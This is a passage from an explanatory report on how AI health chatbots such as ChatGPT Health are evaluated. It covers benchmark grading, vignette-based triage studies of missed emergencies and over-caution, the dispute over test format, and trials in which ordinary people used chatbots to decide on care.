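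A grader from OpenAI might also give higher scores to replies that sound like OpenAI's, but the available evidence doesn't point to a large bias of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, includes scores for several competitors' models, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 60.9 on the professional test, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. GPT-6 Astra got 63.4, which OpenAI later raised to 64.7 after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. A gap of about a point between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

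The choice of cases is a more serious concern. OpenAI decides which conversations to include, and physicians from its network write the criteria. *MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when the company that provides a test also sells the models, and recommends treating the scores as technical evidence that cannot replace trials with clinicians. The same physician network has reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies to help OpenAI improve ChatGPT. A model trained on those physicians' preferences will tend to do well on a test they wrote, even where other doctors would have preferred different answers. OpenAI's best response to this concern is its publication of the test, which outside researchers now use independently, including for *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical tests. Publication also has a drawback, because the questions may end up in later models' training data.

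### Why a good average can hide a dangerous answer

Two models could each average about 60 over 100 questions even if only one of them gives a dangerous answer. The first might score 60 every time. The second might score 61 on 99 questions and minus 40 on the last, where it tells someone having a heart attack to rest.

HealthBench Consensus comes closest to measuring such failures because it covers only the behaviour that physicians agreed was most important. All the models in the table score between 94 and 97 on it. GPT-5 already scored 95.6, and scores have hardly changed after a year of new models. Some of the missing 4 or 5 points are probably grading errors. The rest are cases in which the model failed to do something that several physicians considered essential. A test that counts under-triage separately, like the Mount Sinai study of the January version, measures how a model handles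 emergencies more directly.

The same model can also give both good and bad replies to the same question. OpenAI tested this by putting each HealthBench question to a model 16 times. According to TechRound, a British news site for startups, the worst of the 16 scores could be a third lower than the average. For a model that averages 60, that would be a score of 40, and a user who got that reply couldn't tell that the other 15 were better.

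Even large tests can miss rare dangerous replies. If a model gave no dangerous replies to 525 randomly chosen questions, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 1 in 175. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If each asked one question and 1 reply in 100,000 was dangerous, there would be more than 3,000 dangerous replies a week, but a test with 5,000 conversations would probably contain none. OpenAI's preference for difficult cases helps, because failures should be more common in them than in ordinary use. It also means that nobody can work out from the scores how often ordinary users are harmed.

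In the August update, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on the professional test. OpenAI also found that it made about 60% fewer factual errors on a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, it broke OpenAI's safety rules more often than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, a statistically significant difference that the health scores did not reveal. OpenAI said that it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and that it would keep monitoring after the release.

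### Testing with linked records

In all of these tests, the model is given only what someone has typed. In Health, it is also given the user's medical record, which can include old prescriptions and lack records from some hospitals. OpenAI has published only one substantive sentence about testing with this data, writing in its launch post that physicians "extensively tested Health in ChatGPT before release" and that this helped it measure and improve the product's performance and safety with linked data.

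The post contains no results from that work. OpenAI did not say how many physicians took part, how many questions they asked, whether the records belonged to real patients, or how often the answers were wrong. The health sections of the July, August and September system cards cover only the HealthBench tests and simulated conversations about mental health. OpenAI may have good results that it hasn't published, but it has released no figures on whether linking a record improves ChatGPT's answers or how often ChatGPT relies on a medication list that is two years out of date.

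Such a test is feasible. *InclusionMed* includes a test called PhysicianBench, which runs AI agents in a simulated record system built on FHIR, the same format that hospitals use to send records to ChatGPT. It has 100 cases from 21 specialties and 670 checkpoints, and an agent succeeds at a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. The agents carry out instructions from clinicians, so their scores would not transfer to a patient's questions about her kidneys. But a version for patients could use the same record with and without the second hospital's data, and count how often the chatbot notices that something is missing.

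## Independent tests with written patient cases

OpenAI's health scores are averages and do not show how often ChatGPT tells a seriously ill person to wait. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, measured this for the January version. They gave it vignettes (short written patient cases) and compared its advice with reference answers that physicians had agreed on in advance. In February 2026 they reported in *Nature Medicine* that it had recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The figure, which drew wide press coverage and later appeared in court papers, is based on just two illnesses, and the chatbot usually gave the right advice for one of them.

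### How the Mount Sinai team ran the test

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to a serious asthma attack. Each scenario had two versions, making 60 vignettes in total. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as blood tests, vital signs and examination results.

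The team then varied four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether someone close to the patient had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 versions of each of the 60 vignettes, for a total of 960 responses. Five team members collected the responses between 9 and 11 January, within days of the product's release, and started a new conversation for each one. They logged the underlying model as GPT-5 mini, a small model several generations behind the ones now in ChatGPT.

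In every prompt, the researchers asked the chatbot for a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters. The letter A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. The researchers also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

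Ramaswamy set the reference answers by gathering the clinical guidelines on each scenario, after which he and two other physicians separately assigned a level of urgency. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Mount Sinai described them as "three independent physicians" in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). They worked independently of each other, but all three co-wrote the study. They settled on a single correct level for half the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases.

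### The two illnesses behind the 52%

Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as the sole correct answer. They describe two patients, each with and without test results. The chatbot responded to 16 variations of each vignette and chose C in 33 of the 64 responses.

One patient is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times, which only partly helped. In the version with test results, blood oxygen is slightly low, and the patient can blow out air at only about 60% of their personal best. Carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly raised, which is a bad sign because fast breathing should lower it, and suggests that the patient is tiring. The chatbot chose C in 28 of 32 responses.

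Its explanations make the error look worse. In one, according to the team's reply to the journal's reviewers, it identified the carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation and then played it down. Elsewhere it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although asthma patients lose that ability only when an attack is already severe.

The other patient is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The chatbot told this patient to go to the emergency room in 27 of 32 responses. All five errors occurred when the case included blood test results. The chatbot recognised early or mild ketoacidosis but gave too much weight to normal potassium and kidney results. Asthma accounts for the other 85% of the missed emergencies.

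One of the journal's three reviewers objected that the main claim rested on only four vignettes. In response, the team tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot chose D in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognises emergencies with unmistakable signs but fails when the danger lies in how an illness will progress. That conclusion fits the asthma answers well, but it is broad given that it rests largely on one patient.

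Adding the textbook cases would bring the rate down to 33 of 192, or 17%, which shows how much the percentage depends on which emergencies are included. The lower rate isn't a better estimate of the danger, because the team chose those cases for being obvious and tested them more than two weeks later, possibly on an updated model. The same reviewer pointed out that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if changing a patient's race or insurance hardly affects the answer. The team agreed, and acknowledged in its revised article that nobody had tested whether the failure extends to other acute illnesses.

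The rate also depends on which cases the researchers classed as emergencies. In 12 borderline scenarios, including appendicitis, a bleeding stomach and a blood clot in the leg, they accepted either C or D, and the chatbot gave one of these in 382 of 384 responses. Doctors who considered some of these patients emergencies would have counted every C for those patients as under-triage, which could have made the headline rate higher or lower.

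The asthma result is still worrying because it was consistent across nearly every variation and the case is plausible. People with asthma often have to decide at home whether an attack is bad enough to go to hospital.

### Mild illnesses and a reassuring remark

The January version erred in the other direction on mild cases. When the right answer was to stay at home, it recommended more care in 83 of 128 responses (65%). Most of these errors came when the prompt gave only symptoms. It recommended too much care in 95% of those responses, compared with 34% when the prompt included test results.

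Some of this caution is easy to defend. In one of the four scenarios, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, probably from haemorrhoids, and the chatbot recommended a higher level of care than the reference answer in 31 of 32 responses. Even a routine appointment within weeks counted as over-triage, though many patients with rectal bleeding would want one. The physicians also used the same reference answer for both versions of a scenario. Staying at home with palpitations is easier to recommend once normal results are available, so a chatbot that hasn't been given any may have good reason to suggest a check-up.

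Accuracy was much better for cases of intermediate urgency, at 93% for problems that could wait a few weeks and 77% for those needing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Overall, 25% of the chatbot's responses to the clear-cut vignettes over-triaged the patient and 9% under-triaged them. If real users' problems resembled these vignettes, the January version would have caused more unnecessary visits than missed necessary ones.

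The reassuring remark affected recommendations only in the borderline cases. In those cases, the recommendation differed from the one for the unaltered vignette in 32 of 240 responses with the remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without it (3.3%). The published odds ratio was 11.7, meaning that the odds of a change were nearly 12 times as high with the remark, but the confidence interval is wide (3.7 to 36.6). The raw percentages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The published figure is larger because the statistical model compares responses within each vignette.

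The individual answers are less alarming than the odds ratio of nearly 12, which could be read as showing that a worried patient's relatives can easily talk the chatbot out of sending anyone to hospital. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. In clear-cut urgent cases, the remark made no statistically significant difference, and under-triage was slightly less common with it.

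Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either. In clear-cut urgent cases, the chatbot under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and white patients in 14.3%. According to the paper, the study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

Patients also could not have used the chatbot's stated confidence to decide whether to trust its advice. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for some cases being harder than others.

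### The erratic crisis banner

ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner below a reply, with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The banner is a platform feature, separate from the model's written answer. In the original test, it appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case, the banner appeared in none of the responses, although the triage advice did not change.

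A reviewer thought this might be the most serious failure in the study and asked for more cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote five more scenarios, for a total of seven, and ran each with and without test results, making 14 vignettes. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, according to their supplement. It never appeared for ten of the vignettes, including five of the six in which the patient had a method in mind.

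In Mount Sinai's announcement, the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts only weakly support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with a suicide method in mind, and in 23 of 96 responses to patients who had active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from a single scenario. The team told the reviewers it had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

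The link to the crisis line is better described as erratic, which is still a serious problem. A person in crisis might or might not see it depending on whether they also mention a blood test, and if it doesn't appear, they have no way of knowing that it should have.

### The dispute over the test format

Few people tell a chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D or forbid it to ask questions. For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to find out how much these rules had affected the result. They tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

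Their initial study had 17 cases, which AI models had drafted under a physician's direction. Five models got 64% of the answers right under exam-style rules and 70% when they replied freely to a patient's message. In one asthma case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in 4 of 25 attempts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in none when they had to answer with a letter. Both recommended it in all 25 when they could answer in prose. Two Claude models from Anthropic were right every time in this case, in either format. In an early version of the paper, the group concluded that the format, "not model capability", caused the failures.

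The group then repeated the experiment with Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes, leaving out the variations in race and other details, and the result reversed. Six models scored 82% with the original prompt but 79% when the cases were rewritten in a patient's own words and the models could answer freely. The best score, 84%, came from using the patient's wording but requiring the models to answer with a letter. The group withdrew its general claim that natural conversation improves triage, and the paper's title now reads "not only model capability".

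The paper gives several reasons for the reversal. The 17-case study changed more than one thing at once, and some of its patient messages left out measurements that the exam-style versions included. The 60-case study kept the facts the same, but it exposed a problem with scoring prose responses, which is clearest in the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many responses recommended care less urgent than the emergency room.

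| Vignette | January version, Mount Sinai's prompts | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
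| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters, and they did not always agree, so two cells hold two numbers. Many of the answers did not match any letter. The diabetic patient without test results was typically told to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to take them. The scale has options for "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", but none for "today". The models gave such answers a C, which counted as under-triage.

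A physician in the group, who did not know the judges' verdicts, reviewed a sample of 23 answers and rated 20 as safe. The physician also disagreed with Mount Sinai that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room immediately. This is the opinion of one doctor who co-wrote the critique, just as the doctors who set the reference answers co-wrote the original study. The disagreement seems reasonable when the case gives only symptoms and the patient can still talk normally. Waiting is harder to defend once test results show low oxygen and rising carbon dioxide.

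The critique shows that 52% is not a stable measurement, but the format cannot fully explain the January version's results. When forced to answer with a letter and given the same test results, the six newer models sent the asthma patient to the emergency room every time, while the January version did so in 3 of 16 responses. When the group gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variations of the symptoms-only asthma prompt, it chose the emergency room every time, whereas the January version had chosen it once. The most likely explanation is that the January version did worse on this patient than larger models do because it used a small model or because of how OpenAI had set that model up for the product.

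GPT-5.2's results also show that relying on any single case can be misleading. When it had to answer with a letter, it was right 16 times out of 16 on Mount Sinai's asthma case but 4 times out of 25 on the group's own asthma case.

OpenAI responded to the original study in Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors. A spokesperson welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. Both points are fair, but they would be more convincing if OpenAI published its own rate of under-triage, measured under what it considers typical use.

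### Psychiatric emergencies

Mount Sinai's vignettes included only a few psychiatric patients. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes, covering conditions such as psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Another model turned each one into a message from the patient or a relative, and the chatbots had to choose one of four urgency levels similar to Mount Sinai's.

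The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because every chatbot was given the same 28 emergency vignettes. In all 23 cases, the chatbots advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours and reported high confidence. They often said the patient was deteriorating badly, but justified waiting because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. Similarly, in the asthma answers, the lack of one dramatic sign outweighed several less dramatic ones.

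Far more errors were in the other direction, with 763 of the 786 wrong answers recommending more urgent care than the reference level. For patients who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 20% of the time. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, so part of the difference between them may come from how cautious their developers made them. Caution is probably right for a suicidal patient, but people who are repeatedly told to go to an emergency department for minor distress may start ignoring the advice.

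Accuracy in this study was highest for emergencies and lowest for cases of intermediate urgency, the opposite of Mount Sinai's pattern. Different patients and newer models could both contribute to the difference. The answer format made little difference here. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead of one of the four levels, the chatbots still recognised 96% of emergencies.

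Reference answers are also less certain in psychiatry. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and two clinicians rating the same patient chose the same level only 63% of the time. Two of the study's authors work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. The researchers tested the models directly, outside the consumer apps, so the results do not show whether ChatGPT's crisis banner has become more reliable.

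A suicidal person also needs more from a chatbot than recognition of the emergency. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, a test of advice for older patients, 9 of ChatGPT's 90 responses recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of the 30 cases that called for one, though it did better than the two other chatbots tested.

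### Tests of other models

Independent researchers do not appear to have published a triage test of the July version. The closest substitute is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems. It tested "ChatGPT-5.5", which belongs to the same generation as the free model at the July launch. That model under-triaged in 7 of 150 responses, including 4 of the 50 that concerned high-risk patients. In those 50, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 times and xAI's Grok 4.1 did so 11 times.

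The 8% miss rate in high-risk breathing problems is encouraging compared with the January version's 28 misses in 32 asthma responses, but the patients were different, and easier cases could account for much of the gap. Measuring how much ChatGPT has improved would require running the same vignettes on the old and new versions. Mount Sinai plans to keep testing updated versions and to add children's care, medication safety and languages other than English.

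Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a result from the Mount Sinai test for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, with no errors when the vignette included test results and 25% when it gave only symptoms. The emergencies were the same two illnesses, so this is more evidence that the exam format alone does not explain the January version's result.

The mix of cases in a test can raise or lower a chatbot's score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models reached an overall accuracy of 89% on 50 vignettes. Half of the vignettes required immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%. The models had more trouble distinguishing patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home, which is the decision most users face.

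Another figure, announced in June 2026, comes from a test of older chatbots in autumn 2024. In *Calling Doctor GPT* (2026), Penn State reported that chatbots answer everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), the underlying paper, describes a university competition in which 34 students and staff submitted 212 answers from four models for physicians to rate. About two-thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only 26 came from GPT-4o, which did best, with 85% rated accurate.

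The competition's rules also make the average hard to interpret. One $1,000 prize went to the most accurate entry and another to the entrant whose answers the physicians rated most harmful, so some entrants had a reason to look for bad answers. Only one physician rated each answer, and an answer needed only a middling validity score to count as accurate. The paper is a useful record of the questions people chose for themselves in 2024, but OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

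### What a single message leaves out

Written cases let researchers test emergencies that would be too dangerous to study in real patients. Researchers can also change one detail and keep the rest of the case the same, which is how Mount Sinai researchers found that a normal blood test could make the crisis banner disappear. Written cases work well for finding specific faults like this, but they are much less suited to estimating how often a conversational product gives dangerous advice.

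Much of the problem is that the chatbot gets only one turn. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question. An asthma patient might reply that the inhaler has stopped working, which could change the advice. They recommend tests with several turns, in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance. This would keep the facts constant while giving the chatbot credit for asking about them.

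*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two triage tools by having them interview simulated patients from 40 cases built from hospital records. One tool was GPT-5.2 with instructions for triage, and the other combined a statistical model with a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. Critical care doctors rated both on 13 qualities, and both got their lowest marks for whether they had asked enough. GPT-5.2 still scored 5.2 out of 6, against 4.1 for the yes-or-no tool, but its simulated patient was unusually helpful, answering briefly and almost never expressing doubt.

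The yes-or-no tool was also handicapped because its simulated patient answered "no" whenever the hospital notes did not mention a symptom, and 78% of all answers were negative. The same confusion between an absent symptom and an unrecorded one can arise in real conversations and records.

The researchers also compared both tools with the urgency levels that triage nurses had recorded for 10,030 emergency visits. GPT-5.2 chose a less urgent level than the nurses in 13% of cases, and the yes-or-no tool did so in 30%. These rates don't directly measure how often the tools would advise someone to stay at home. The nurses had seen the patients and their vital signs, but the tools had not, and GPT-5.2's errors with the sickest patients were almost always by one level on a five-level hospital scale. Every patient in the sample was later admitted, so the comparison provides little evidence about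 people who needed no hospital care.

None of these tests shows how linked records affect the chatbot's advice. Mount Sinai pasted test results into the message and told the chatbot to ignore everything else, so its study did not use the feature that distinguishes ChatGPT Health from ordinary ChatGPT. The pasted results, which hint at what a linked record might do, raised overall accuracy on clear-cut cases from 55% to 78%, mainly by preventing needless alarm about mild illnesses. In emergencies, under-triage went from 47% without results to 56% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but in the ketoacidosis case, every error came with normal-looking numbers that the chatbot had treated as reassuring.

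A researcher could test this by giving the July version the same asthma message in three accounts: one with no linked data, one with a record of an earlier admission to intensive care, and one with a year of normal check-ups. The admission should make the chatbot more cautious, because such patients are at greater risk of a fatal attack. The normal check-ups should not stop it from sending a wheezing patient to hospital.

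Even that experiment would start from a message written by someone who knows which details matter. The asthma vignette includes the 12 hours of wheezing and the four uses of the inhaler, but a frightened patient might type only that their chest feels tight. Experiments such as a trial by researchers at Oxford examine what people choose to mention and what they do with the answer.

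## Experiments in which ordinary people use a chatbot

Someone with a tight chest has to choose what to tell the chatbot, make sense of the reply and decide whether to seek care. They may stay at home even if the chatbot recognises the illness, so a model's score on written cases is a poor predictor of how its users will fare.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how well 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom decided what to do about imaginary symptoms. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

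Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed level of care, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The illnesses ranged from hay fever and a cold to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. Every scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

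Participants said which health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers, with no more than two from any one person.

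The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, with no person in between:

| Chatbot | Alone: names a relevant condition | With a participant: mentions one during the chat | Alone: chooses the right level of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone. In each of the three chatbot groups, at most 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition and at most 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which works out to a little under half of its answers. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, against 20% for random guessing, and people in all four groups tended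 to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The trial compared people using chatbots with a control group using web searches, so it isn't evidence that someone with nothing else to consult would be better off without a chatbot.

Communication also explains less of the result for the level of care than for the illness. The chatbots alone chose the right level in only 56% of cases, so people who followed their advice exactly would still have gone to the wrong place 44% of the time. For naming the illness, the chatbots alone succeeded in 95% of cases, and participants using them in about a third. The scoring may exaggerate that gap somewhat, because a single match was enough and a chatbot asked to name all the relevant conditions can list many, whereas participants named 1.33 on average.

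### Where the right answer got lost

On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, 26 percentage points lower than when they were given the full scenario. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, also reports that the right diagnosis often came up, but the person was no longer considering it by the end of the chat.

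Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of chatbot and scenario. In 16, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One participant with gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. Two first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as users provided more details. Another two focused their replies on a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number.

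The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a case of bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. The chatbot suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other participant got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The researchers present the pair as evidence that small changes in wording can reverse the advice, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which a doctor would listen for. Even without that detail, a terrible headache with a stiff neck is alarming, and GPT-4o could have asked how the pain began.

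Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were right, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". After the trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although the control group had been better at naming the illness.

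Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The researchers gave the chatbots medical exam questions about the same illnesses, and in several cases a chatbot scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how hard real people found it. This is a reason to be cautious about Heerschap and colleagues' tests of triage tools, which used interviews with simulated patients.

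Nobody in the trial was ill, however, and each participant earned £2.25. Real patients have more reason to read the reply carefully and can notice their pain getting worse, but they may also be frightened and don't have a written description of their symptoms to consult. It is hard to know which of these differences matter more.

People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people described an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed that a chatbot would read the description and others that a doctor would. Those writing for the chatbot averaged 229 characters, compared with 256 for the doctor, and their reports were less suitable for judging urgency. The difference is only about five words, but that is enough to mention that a symptom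 came on suddenly. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time. The researchers suspect that people expect a machine to ignore what is unique about them, and they recommend that chatbots ask for missing details.

Linked medical records would fill only some of these gaps, since they can't show how a headache started this morning.

### Whether newer chatbots ask for what is missing

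The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that are now out of date. In *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, published on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, they reply that studies of newer systems in patient triage suggest the same problems remain. The triage tests on written cases do show newer models making mistakes, but they involve no human users, so they cannot show whether people still miss answers that the model gets right on its own. The researchers are more cautious in the paper itself, where they expect newer models to do better on medical tests but leave open whether users would benefit.

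Huazhong University of Science and Technology sponsored a larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which has finished. Its registration lists 6,360 participants between April and July 2025. The trial compares a chatbot with an ordinary internet search, as the Oxford trial largely did, but the results do not appear to be public.

A more promising reply is that newer chatbots ask for the facts people leave out. OpenAI's physician panel counted this in favour of GPT-5.5 Instant, but the questions help only if people notice and answer them.

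In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google had 130 Americans with health questions of their own each try two chatbots in random order: the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask for context. The standard model asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, while the other asked at least one in 96%.

In an earlier round of interviews by the same Google team, a chatbot asked its questions within long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants directly answered any of them. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. The team then moved the questions into a separate column, and people started answering. Participants in the final experiment found this version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference for using it again. The study measured satisfaction but not the accuracy of the answers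 people got, and the new layout could account for some of the improvement.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google study, did measure accuracy. It recruited unpaid Fitbit users in the United States who had real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed a conversation with one of five chatbots, assigned at random. One chatbot let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does. Two asked the standard questions of a medical interview, and the other two chose their own questions.

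The four chatbot versions that asked questions scored about 28% higher on diagnostic accuracy, on average, than the version that let the user lead. A list of possible diagnoses counted as correct if one of its top five matched the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a clinician. The chatbots produced a correct list in 77.5% of cases when they asked standard interview questions and in 72.1% when they asked their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

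This study is the best evidence for the reply to the Oxford trial, because participants described their own illnesses and the researchers randomised the style of conversation. But only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some had already seen a clinician about their symptoms, so they may have known which details to mention. The study also did not measure whether people chose the right level of care, where a mistake does most harm. In the Oxford trial, seeing a correct list on the screen was often not enough for people to make that choice correctly.

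Breda and colleagues also compared the chatbots with doctors on 517 cases, and the chatbots' lists were more accurate. The doctors worked from transcripts of the chatbots' interviews and could not ask their own questions. The result shows that the chatbots drew good conclusions from those interviews, but a doctor might have asked different questions.

### Patients who already had an appointment

Google has also run a clinic test of a chatbot that asks patients questions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talked to AMIE, a medical chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Payment was $25 per patient, later raised to $50. Google employees and the hospital's doctors ran the study together, without a control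 group.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. However, the clinic had sent AMIE's list to the patient's doctor before the appointment, so AMIE could have influenced the diagnosis it was judged against. Reviewers who did not know which treatment plans were AMIE's rated them about as safe as the doctors' plans but less practical and less cost-effective.

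A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. That is reassuring about the wording of AMIE's replies, but clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. The physician also corrected any errors with the patient immediately afterwards, and few people using ChatGPT at home have anyone to do that.

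*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of another chatbot, PreA, with a control group, which the Boston study lacked. Before seeing a specialist, patients used PreA alone, used it with help from staff or did not use it. The main outcomes were the length of the consultation, the coordination of care and how easily doctor and patient communicated. These outcomes are relevant to preparing for an appointment, which is one of the uses OpenAI promotes, but they do not show whether a chatbot helps someone decide to make one.

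### From advice to a doctor's visit

Researchers seldom track where people go after getting advice. A review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that the evidence on people's willingness to use chatbots for self-diagnosis and follow their advice was based largely on what they intended to do. Even *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, which covers 116,890 sessions on the symptom-checking website Symptomate, relies on what users said they planned to do.

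In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) studied what patients did after using a symptom checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. The tool, made by the Berlin company Ada Health, is not a language model like ChatGPT. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* explains that it asks a series of questions and uses a Bayesian network, which links illnesses to symptoms by probability, to suggest conditions and a level of urgency. Because the tool asks questions, users do not have to guess which facts to volunteer.

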